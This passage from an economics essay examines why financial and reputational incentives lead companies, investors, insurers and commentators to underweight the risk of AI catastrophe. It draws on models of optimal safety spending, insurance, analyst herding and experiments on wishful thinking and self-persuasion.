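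How much one company achieves by holding back depends on where the danger comes from. If the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome for everyone, and a rival is a month behind, holding back changes little. But if five companies each run an independent 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%, and one company's withdrawal reduces it to 34%. That reduction is a large benefit to the world, but the company that withdraws receives hardly any of it.

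Some people are also harder to replace than others. One commenter on Miller's essay accepted that an ordinary worker might gain nothing by quitting, but pointed out that a chief executive controls how the company spends its money. A fund that supplies a large share of a company's capital is also hard to replace. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a better excuse for a small shareholder than for a lead investor, but anyone who profits from AI has a reason to find it convincing.

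Miller tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, which competition law would normally forbid. Another commenter objected that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

### How much prevention would be worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society should spend, which can be used to judge how far private incentives fall short. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines one representative person choosing between spending on herself today and spending to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. In the main version, she cares only about people who are already alive.

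American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base this figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

People should keep spending on prevention until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Jones turns this into a formula for *s*, the share of income to spend:

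*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious numbers: *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *v* = 180. Their product is 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be justified.

Jones's fuller model allows for diminishing returns to spending on risk reduction. The baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes.

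| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2 |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, was worthwhile in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, the best amount was zero.

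With the other baseline numbers unchanged, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero once the risk falls below about a quarter of 1%, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore accept all of Jones's reasoning and still oppose the spending. Jones assumes a range of risks and does not try to show that AI is dangerous.

His figures do show how much smaller the owners' financial stake is than the public's stake. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, it is worth $34 trillion to them together. Removing a 1% chance of losing a $1 trillion company is worth $10 billion to its owners, or about 0.03% as much. Removing the risk would also protect the owners' own lives, but they can't buy that protection without providing it to everyone else.

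Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, explains the gap in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A company can keep the profits from a more capable AI system, while the benefits of safety work spread to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Leigh expects companies to invest too much in capability and too little in safety. (He gives Jones's baseline as above 8% of GDP, but that is the average of the simulations.)

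Jones's benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari replies that Covid deaths were plain to see, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and the benefits of spending to reduce it are less clear. He suggests comparing AI with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also doubts that safety can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI.

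Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but uses asteroid defence to examine whether countries really spend this way to prevent extinction. NASA has shown that it can change an asteroid's path, and Chevalier guesses that American efforts have halved the danger from devastating impacts. She estimates that this reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, at a cost of about $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

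No company makes money from letting asteroids hit the Earth, so profit cannot explain the low spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may struggle to judge very small probabilities, or may value humanity's survival at less than the sum of individual lives. Countries can also leave others to pay, and most spend almost nothing. All of these problems affect spending on AI safety too, and AI also has investors who profit from faster development. Spending on AI safety would probably be somewhat low even without those investors, so low spending is weak evidence of their influence.

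### Investors who own a bit of everything

The argument so far applies to owners who hold shares in only one company. Many large pension funds and index funds are closer to "universal owners", which hold shares in nearly every listed company. A universal owner cannot ignore the harm one company does to the rest of the economy, because that harm can lower the value of its other shares.

In the earlier example, the AI company could pay $1 trillion of damages after a disaster, leaving $4 trillion of harm uncompensated. Suppose half of this falls on other listed companies, through ruined equipment and lost sales. Listed companies as a group would then lose $3 trillion in a disaster, so the release would have an expected cost to them of $120 billion. A fund that owned 1% of every listed company would bear $1.2 billion of that expected cost, so it should vote against the release. With these numbers,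 it should object if more than a fifth of the uncompensated harm would fall on other listed companies.

This is a good reply to the judgment-proof argument when a disaster, such as a long power cut or a payments system failure, would mainly damage businesses. Selling the AI company's shares would not protect the fund's other holdings, so the fund has reason to use its votes. Even a disaster traced to one AI company could hurt the others. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) predicts that a disaster large enough to trigger its proposed insurance would make AI shares fall sharply across the sector.

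The reply is weaker when the harm falls on people. An epidemic that killed many retired people could be a catastrophe without reducing company profits much. Universal owners also gain if AI raises profits across their other holdings, which could outweigh their fear of a disaster. They may have little control, since founders often keep most of the votes and some AI companies are not listed. And each fund would prefer another fund to pay for the campaign, since all would benefit equally.

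A universal owner benefits from preventing extinction because it keeps its portfolio if humanity survives, even though it couldn't collect on a bet that everyone will die. But its portfolio is worth far less than the lives at stake. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. An investor who owned $100 trillion of shares and counted only financial losses would take account of about 3% of that. If extinction was decades away, discounting would reduce the figure further.

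A pension fund that counted its members' lives as well as their savings would have much the same reason to pay for prevention as the person in Jones's model. But trustees usually see their job as protecting pensions, and a fund that spent its members' money on reducing extinction risk would share the benefit with eight billion people who had paid nothing. Universal ownership makes investors care about damage to the economy, but not about most of what extinction would destroy.

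### Why insurers can't fill the gap

Insurers could in principle make AI companies pay the full cost of the harm they might do, by charging premiums that reflect the risk. In the earlier example, a fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $500 billion. If the owners had to buy that policy, they would expect to lose $320 billion from the release, the same as society, and would cancel it.

They would not buy liability insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. Shavell points out that this portion is 70% of the premium for the man with $30,000 who insures himself against $100,000 of harm. For the AI company, it is 80%.

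Insurers could not sell such a policy either, for two reasons given in AI Frontiers. They set prices from long records of past losses, which don't exist for advanced AI, and a large enough disaster could exceed the capital of any one insurer and strain the companies that insure insurers. Car insurance works because accidents are mostly independent of one another, so one year's premiums can cover that year's crashes, but a fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

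An insurer that can't price a risk can exclude it, by adding a clause that removes AI-related claims from an ordinary business policy. Some American insurers moved towards such clauses in late 2025 and 2026. An exclusion gives a business that uses AI more reason to be careful, because it has to pay for any harm itself, but only up to the value of its assets. It is not a forecast of catastrophe. Insurers have nearer worries, such as the lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, accusing AI companies' chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide. An insurer also has no financial reason to exclude extinction, since nobody would make a claim. (Prospectuses, discussed later, are where AI companies describe their own insurance to investors.)

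Shavell shows that if governments make insurance compulsory, companies may take less care. He imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can see how well the company trains its operators, it can charge less for good training. If it can't, the company may train them less than it would have with its own $200 million at stake. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't. An AI company's insurer would therefore need to see how the company trains and tests its models.

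Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, but it limits their total liability. The government also sold some operators extra protection. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that the fee was each plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate. A careful operator paid as much as a careless one whose plant had the same maximum power, so the fee could not have encouraged safer operation. The precedent shows that a government can arrange compensation for accidents in a dangerous industry, but it offers little guidance on how to make the industry safer.

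### Proposals to change the incentives

AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest from the AI company. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. A company with a better independent safety rating would pay less interest, which would give it a financial reason to improve safety before any disaster occurred.

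The bonds would provide little cover, however. AI Frontiers assumes that five companies would each pay about $10 million a year, which at interest of 10% to 14% would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. It thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory. By comparison, Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion. A discount of a few million dollars for better safety would hardly affect a company that expected to gain $200 billion from a release.

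Because no one could collect on a bet on extinction, the bonds' prices would also reflect only disasters that leave investors alive. AI Frontiers argues that the bonds would still reduce extinction risk by encouraging safer practices. That is plausible to the extent that the precautions that prevent survivable disasters also prevent extinction.

If one AI company caused more harm than it could pay for, Friedman would make the others cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. Suppose there were five companies, each worth $1 trillion, so that together they could just pay for the $5 trillion disaster. The company planning the release would still expect to gain $80 billion, because its own maximum loss would not change. But its four rivals would each expect to lose up to $100 billion from a release that earned them nothing, so they would have good reason to inspect its work and press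 it to stop.

The scheme is more ambitious than ordinary insurance because it would weaken the incentive to race. But it could fail when victims needed it most, because the rivals would no longer be worth $4 trillion if all AI shares crashed after the disaster. Friedman also acknowledges that it depends on courts finding the first company liable.

None of these payments could deter a company from causing extinction, because no one would be left to order or receive them. A deterrent has to make the company pay beforehand. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that suggest a company was also risking uninsurable harm. Trout doubts that courts could identify such accidents reliably, and thinks companies might see lawyers as a safer investment than safety measures.

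Trout would instead charge AI developers a compulsory fee each time they trained a large model. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the danger, and the fee would be higher for riskier training. The government would cover damage from survivable disasters and could spend the fees on safety research. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay damages after extinction either, but the fee does not rely on anyone paying afterwards, so it would still give developers a reason to reduce the risk before training began.

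Honest estimates are hard to get. Trout suggests paying experts more when their answer is more common than the group predicted, a method designed to make honesty the best strategy if most of the others are honest. A developer would still benefit financially from a low estimate, so Trout proposes excluding each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee.

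## Theory and career records: the reputational cost of warning

An AI developer that had to pay Trout's fee would have money at stake, but most people who talk about AI in public would not. An analyst, fund manager or columnist can instead lose a reputation for good judgement, and warning about AI puts that reputation at risk in a way that staying silent does not. Economists use the term "career concerns" for how people's choices are affected by the way future employers, clients or audiences will judge them. Such concerns might explain why people who own no AI shares, or who could keep their shares and speak honestly, still say little about the danger.

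John Maynard Keynes described the problem in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), writing about investors who answer to committees, boards or banks. An investor who takes the long view looks rash to them. If she succeeds, her success confirms their view that she is rash, and if she fails in the short run, they show her little mercy. Experience teaches, Keynes concluded, that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

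Keynes also explained why professional investors spend little time on distant dangers. Someone who can sell a share on any day only has to worry about what might change before she sells it. Keynes pointed out that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment worth 30 if the market will price it at 20 in three months. By the same logic, an investor who thinks the risks of AI make a share worth only 20 can sensibly pay 25 for it if she expects other people to pay 30. Her own view of AI matters less than her guess about other people's views. Keynes compared this to a newspaper competition in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick.

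### Why managers copy one another

Keynes gave no data or model. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) supplied a model in which managers who care about their reputations ignore what they know and copy other managers.

Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to make the same kind of investment. Smart managers have private information that is usually right, while "dumb" managers have only noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. The managers care only about their employers' opinion of them, which employers revise after seeing what each manager does and whether the investment pays off.

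Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all managers are smart, that a smart manager's information is right 80% of the time, and that the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets bad news. The two cancel out, so she still thinks the odds are even. Suppose also that smart managers always receive the same news. A disagreement then suggests that at least one of the two is dumb, and employers will wonder whether it is her. The table gives the chance they would put on her being smart if they assume her choice matches the news she received.

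| The second manager's choice | Investment succeeds | Investment fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first manager and invests | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Follows her own information and declines | 13% | 53% | 33% |

If she and the other manager are both wrong, her standing slips from 50% to 46%, but if she alone is wrong, it falls to 13%. (Keynes's remark is not quite true on these numbers, because her standing is still higher if she succeeds alone than if she fails with the other manager. But she has to choose before she knows the result.) Employers will eventually realize that she would have invested whatever her information was, so they will learn nothing from her choice. Her standing will then stay at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

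Scharfstein and Stein believed that the result depended on smart managers tending to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* that it usually doesn't. If the managers' information is independent and the odds are exactly even, the second manager does equally well by copying or being honest. If everyone instead starts out thinking that the investment has a 60% chance of success, her average standing is 48% if she copies and 42% if she is honest.

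In this second version, suppose the investment earns $1 million if it succeeds and loses $2 million if it fails. At a 60% chance of success, her clients would lose $200,000 on average, but she invests anyway because her reputation depends on whether she predicts the result correctly, not on how much money is at stake. An employer who judges people by how often they are right gives them no reason to mention an unlikely catastrophe, however large.

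Agreement alone does not show that anyone is herding. In a survey for the International Monetary Fund, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) see nothing surprising in investors with similar information reacting in similar ways. By their definition, an investor herds only if learning what others have decided changes her decision. A hundred analysts who never mention extinction may have read the same material and found it unconvincing. And when people do copy others, it is sometimes because they think the others know something, which can be sensible.

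The theory predicts that people with a high reputation will speak up first. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, they herd less because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. There is some evidence of this among stock analysts. Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts' forecasts strayed further from the consensus than younger analysts' did. So an eminent scientist who warns about AI and a junior analyst who keeps quiet might hold the same opinion.

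### When forecasters exaggerate

Reputation can also push people towards extreme forecasts. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare two ways of rewarding forecasters that push their forecasts in opposite directions.

Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 6%. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 4%, halfway between them. Now suppose her audience assumes her forecast is honest and later judges her by how accurate her evidence must have been. A forecast of 4% would reveal that her evidence pointed to 6%. But she thinks 4% is the most likely outcome, so she would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 4%. To give that impression, she has to forecast 3%, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast.

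An audience that understands this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts are then no longer biased towards the consensus, but they are vaguer and contain less of what the forecaster knows. Public comment on AI is often vague in this way. For example, saying that AI brings serious risks as well as great opportunities can't embarrass a commentator later.

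In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, the same woman would forecast more than 4%. She would share the prize with many others if growth were near the consensus, but would have few rivals if the result were unusual. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) applies this to public attention. Most of it goes to whoever came closest, so a forecaster who exaggerates is less likely to win but gets more attention if she does.

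Ottaviani and Sørensen cite empirical work in which forecasters' errors had the pattern that a contest would produce, with high forecasts tending to be too high. This suggests that professionals do not always stay close to the consensus. Whether reputation encourages people to play the danger from AI down or up depends on who rewards them and for what.

### What a warning pays

This table shows the trade-off an AI commentator faces, using illustrative numbers for gains and losses of reputation.

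| What happens | She warned | She stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| A disaster that most people survive | +10 | −2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she puts the chance of a survivable disaster at 5% and ignores extinction for now. Warning is worth −0.45 to her on average (0.95 × −1 + 0.05 × 10), and silence is worth −0.10 (0.05 × −2). She therefore keeps quiet, even though she would gain ten times as much from a correct warning as she would lose from a false one. Warning becomes the better choice only when the chance of disaster exceeds one in thirteen, or about 7.7%.

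If she adds a 5% chance that everyone dies, the value of warning rises slightly, from −0.45 to −0.40, and only because it is less likely that anyone will be left to ridicule her. Extinction would have to be 35% likely for warning to be worth as much to her as silence.

Now suppose that alarming claims attract an audience, so she sells more books, gets more invitations or raises more donations. If this is worth 0.5 to her whatever happens later, warning is worth +0.05 and is better for her than silence. Any reward above 0.35 would make warning the better choice, and a reward above 1 would do so even for someone who was sure there was no danger. She also receives the reward before any disaster, like the money in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, so she benefits from it even if extinction follows. The ITWeb column's suspicion of AI companies amounts to a claim that this reward is large for them.

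Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they surely differ between audiences. A bank's clients may punish a remark that a podcast's listeners would enjoy. The payoffs in the table also depend on there being a date by which everyone can see that nothing happened. A commentator who warns of disaster "this century" will probably retire before anyone can call her wrong, so a vague warning puts her reputation at much less risk than a dated one.

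### Keeping up with an index

Fund managers have less room to be vague, because clients can compare their returns with a stock market index every quarter. Many managers' pay and job security depend on the difference. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up roughly a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Not all of their value depends on AI, but a manager who avoided AI shares on safety grounds would have had to leave out much of the index.

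Suppose that AI shares are a third of the index and rise by 30% a year for three years, while other shares rise by 6% a year (again, invented numbers). A client who put $100 into the index would have $153. A client of the cautious manager, who owns no AI shares for them, would have $119. If AI shares halve in the fourth year and other shares stay flat, the index investment falls to $116, and the cautious manager's client is finally ahead by $3. By then, many of her other clients may have left. Managers who held the index lost 24% that year, but they have little to explain because everyone else lost money too. Records of past booms are needed to tell how long clients really wait.

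Keynes also noted that an investor who ignores short-term price movements needs larger reserves and can't safely rely on borrowed money, so a cautious manager has to be patient with her own capital as well as her clients'.

This explains well what managers buy but, like the lack of a payoff after extinction, only weakly explains what they say. It doesn't apply to index funds, whose managers don't choose which shares to buy.

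### Which analysts got promoted

The best career records come from stock analysts, who publish dated, numerical forecasts of company profits. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed 12,336 of them at 619 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they recorded which analysts moved to or from the ten most prestigious houses, where salaries were much higher and could exceed $15 million a year.

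They scored each analyst with at least three years of forecasts on how accurate she was compared with other analysts covering the same companies, and on how often her forecasts were above the consensus. They then compared analysts with similar experience, and compared optimists only with analysts of similar accuracy. In a typical year, 2.73% of analysts at the lower-status houses moved up and 7.77% of those at the top houses moved down. The table shows how much those chances changed for analysts with extreme scores.

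| Group of analysts | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | −52% | +62% |
| Most accurate tenth | +41% | −32% (not significant) |
| Most optimistic tenth | +90% | −38% |
| Most pessimistic tenth | −6% (not significant) | +10% (not significant) |

Optimism nearly doubled an analyst's chance of promotion, from 2.73% to about 5.2%. Hong and Kubik think the most likely reason is that optimists persuade people to buy shares, which earns their employer commissions and banking business. Accuracy relative to other analysts also mattered, but absolute accuracy had almost no effect. A mistake that everyone else had also made therefore did little harm to an analyst's career, much as Scharfstein and Stein's model would suggest.

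The bottom row of the table gives less support to the idea that employers punish warnings, because pessimists did about as well as analysts in the middle. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate penalty, but they clearly show a reward for optimism. If AI commentary works the same way, promotions go to people who praise the technology, and those who warn of catastrophe do no worse than those who say nothing about it.

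A bank that rewards optimism does not have to convince or silence a doubtful analyst, because it can give her job to an optimist. Hong and Kubik recall that Jonathan Cohen, who used valuation models and could not accept the numbers technology companies gave him, left Merrill Lynch in the 1990s. The bank hired Henry Blodget, a former business reporter who was happy to follow the companies' projections.

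Accuracy seems to have mattered less to analysts' careers during the technology boom. Before 1996, analysts in the least accurate tenth were about eight percentage points more likely to move down, and that gap shrank by about three and a half points in the late 1990s. Hong and Kubik also report that optimism mattered more in those years, but their estimates of that change are not statistically significant.

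### Analysts whose banks had a stake

Many analysts work for banks that also underwrite (organize) sales of companies' new shares. The bank wants the sale to succeed, and its analysts then publish opinions on the same shares. An analyst at a bank that had underwritten an AI company's share sale would be in this position.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, used American data from 1990 and 1991 to compare shares recommended by the underwriter's own analysts with shares that analysts at unconnected brokers rated "buy". The underwriters' picks did worse before the recommendation, when it came out, and afterwards. The underperformance afterwards matters most, because it means that investors had not fully allowed for the bias. Michaely and Womack also asked roughly 30 investment professionals to explain the underwriters'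 optimism, and the professionals favoured conflict of interest over honest error.

Hong and Kubik's records suggest how banks encouraged optimism. For an analyst who covered no companies whose share sales her employer had recently handled, being among the most optimistic tenth cut her chance of moving down by 1.7 percentage points. If such companies made up 5% of those she covered, it cut her chance by about three points more, and poor accuracy also did her less harm. Both differences are only weakly significant. *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) examined where analysts' employers earned their revenue and found that recommendations were more favourable where the conflict of interest was larger.

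Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, defends the conflicted analysts. He argues that securities law makes it costly for a bank to state openly the good news it learns about a company, and that a glowing report from its analyst was a credible way to pass that news on. Someone close to an AI company may likewise know reassuring things that outsiders don't. The argument is fair in general, but it is hard to reconcile with Michaely and Womack's finding that the stocks underwriters favoured later performed poorly.

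All of these studies compare different analysts or different banks, and optimists may differ from pessimists in unmeasured ways. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* partly avoids this problem by comparing the same analysts' forecasts for different companies. Analysts who cover banks are sometimes writing about a possible future employer. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which made the final forecast easier for the bank to beat. They showed no such pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The analysts with the most biased forecasts were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

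So career concerns encourage people to say what a future employer would like to hear, which isn't always optimistic. For these analysts, what employers would like to hear changed between January and December. A researcher who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to sound confident about the technology, while one who hopes to work for a group that campaigns against AI development has a reason to sound worried.

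### Fame and accuracy

Columnists and broadcasters answer to audiences rather than brokerage houses. The best-known evidence on them comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared 284 experts' forecasts of political and economic events over about two decades with what happened. The experts whom the media consulted most were less accurate than their less well-known colleagues. Tetlock found that people who explained everything with one big idea forecast badly but made good guests, because they were confident and easy to follow.

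The media's preference for confident guests doesn't favour either side of the argument about AI. A producer looking for a lively guest could book someone who is certain of doom or someone who finds the idea ridiculous, but would pass over someone who puts the chance between 1% and 10% and explains why she can't narrow it down. Tetlock's result also doesn't show that fame makes people careless, because the media may pick confident people, who were less accurate to begin with.

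### Forecasts that nobody can score

An earnings forecast can be checked within months. The analysts Hong and Kubik studied each covered about nine companies a year, so after three years an employer could judge them on dozens of results. Predictions of extinction produce no such record, which limits how far the evidence about analysts applies to AI.

The usual score for a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, which averages 0.09. A forecaster who says 0% scores 0 if it doesn't happen and 1 if it does, which averages 0.10, so the honest forecast is better by only 0.01 on average.

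Anyone who checks a forecast of human extinction will find that it hasn't happened, so a low forecast can never receive a bad score. A forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0, even if the real chance was 60%. Forecasts of survivable disasters are easier to score, but such disasters are rare, and a single decade without one can't show whether the right probability was 2% or 20%.

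A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model assumes that a forecast has no effect on the outcome, which is reasonable for one analyst's forecast of next year's economic growth. But a warning about AI is often meant to make governments act, and if they act and the disaster never comes, the person who warned them looks wrong.

Their model also relies on the audience eventually learning the truth. If the audience can never find out who was right, a forecaster's reputation can't depend on accuracy, and two forecasters who care only about reputation will say whatever the audience already admires, even if one is privately terrified and the other is calm. The admired estimate of catastrophic risk might be low in an investment bank and high among worried AI researchers. Real people also care about the truth, so this is an extreme case, but it gives a reason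 to be wary of consensus on either side.

One partial substitute for a score is to test people on nearer-term questions, such as whether an AI system will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by next year. Their answers show who understands the technology, but not who is right about whether a capable system would kill everyone.

Tetlock and three colleagues proposed another in 2021, called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and the closest prediction wins. Forecasts can be scored at once, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Forecasters have a reason to study the evidence carefully if that is the easiest way to predict what other careful forecasters will conclude. Trout's plan for paying experts relies on a similar assumption.

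But this is very close to the newspaper competition Keynes described. If each group expects the other to say 1%, its best answer is 1%, whatever the evidence suggests. Choosing forecasters with good records on other questions helps only if they have knowledge in common, rather than a habit of giving low numbers that scored well on questions where nothing much happened.

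## Experiments: do financial stakes change what people believe?

The optimistic analysts whom brokerage houses promoted may have believed their forecasts, or they may have published numbers they privately doubted. Promotion records can't show which, because they contain only what the analysts published. Experimenters can test this more directly by giving someone a reason to want a particular answer, asking her for a private estimate and paying her for accuracy. She then earns more by being honest, so if her estimate still leans towards the answer that suits her, she has probably come to believe it.

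The experimenter also has to decide at random who gains from which answer. People who already expect AI to go well are more likely to buy AI shares, so a shareholder's optimism doesn't show that owning the shares changed her mind.

### Farmers and bakers

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) is the simplest test of whether financial stakes change what people believe. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics, charts of what he called wheat prices and asked them to predict the price at a later date. About half were "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and the rest were "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. For most participants, each £1,000 on the price was worth £1 in real money. Participants also earned a bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session, for an accurate prediction.

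Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap is under 4% of the range, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A cautious Farmer had a reason to predict a low price, since she would then earn a bonus if her wheat sold badly. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted afterwards that they had deliberately skewed their answers. With them included, the gap is £390.

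Larger bonuses did not shrink the gap. It was £298 when the top bonus was £1, £569 at £2 and £645 at £5, although the increase could be chance. Mayraz used this to compare two theories of wishful thinking. In the economists Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of "optimal expectations", people balance the pleasure of hope against the cost of being wrong. In Mayraz's own theory, wishes affect judgement whatever the error costs. Let *κ* be what a participant gains from each pound on the price, *σ*² her uncertainty about the price (its variance) and *α* the size of the accuracy bonus. The two theories then give:

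- Optimal expectations: bias is proportional to *κσ*²/*α*
- Mayraz's theory: bias is proportional to *κσ*²

Under the first formula, a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth of its size. The data are inconsistent with that, but they are consistent with some other theories in which people take more care when mistakes cost more.

Both formulas imply more bias where people are less certain, and Mayraz found that too. The gap was £635 on the charts that left participants least confident and £269 on the others. He points out that people with a lot at stake can pay for better information. This should reduce the bias, but only if information can settle the question, and he treats persistent disagreement among experts as a sign that it can't. If he is right, wishful thinking could have a large effect on estimates of AI catastrophe, which vary widely.

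Other experiments in which only money was at stake have found no optimistic bias. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, tested whether people give good financial news more weight than bad news, and found that on average they treated the two alike. One positive result from students looking at price charts is therefore modest support for the idea that owning a share makes people sincerely optimistic about it.

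### Taking a side

Many people in the AI business also have to argue for it to clients, recruits or the press. The evidence that arguing for a position changes people's beliefs is stronger than the evidence that financial stakes do.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had 94 people negotiate in pairs over a road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each then guessed what a real judge had awarded, earning a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would think fair. Then they bargained over real money, at $1 for every $10,000 in the case. Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, and others only after making their estimates.

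Learning their roles first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award by about $25,000, and the gap between what they thought was fair by about $26,000. The judge had awarded $30,560. Pairs who learned their roles early also settled less often. This is the best evidence against mere posturing, because everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, and people who learned it late could have postured just as hard. The likely reason, given in Autor's (2006) lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later.

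Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found an effect in the same direction but much smaller. The effect on guesses about the judge was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original, according to a table in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), *Self-Persuasion*. A further statistical test of the new data indicated that there was more likely no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, which seems generous.

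Schwardmann and colleagues also ran the most realistic test of this kind at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers at random to argue for or against a motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before speaking, they answered questions such as whether more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area (the European zone without internal border checks). They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. The researchers offered prizes for accuracy and collected answers from 473 debaters on 19 motions.

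| What the debaters estimated | Gap between the two sides before the debate |
|---|---|
| Probability that convenient facts were true | 7.2 percentage points |
| Probability that the same side would win elsewhere | 5.9 percentage points |
| Donations to a charity linked to the motion | No clear effect |

Raising the accuracy prize from €5 to €50 left the gap in factual beliefs about the same. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that change could be due to chance. Hearing the other side for an hour did not close either gap, even though debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. More experienced debaters had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the less experienced, but their gap in confidence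 was no smaller. Judges gave higher scores to speakers who believed their side, so conviction may help people whose job is persuasion.

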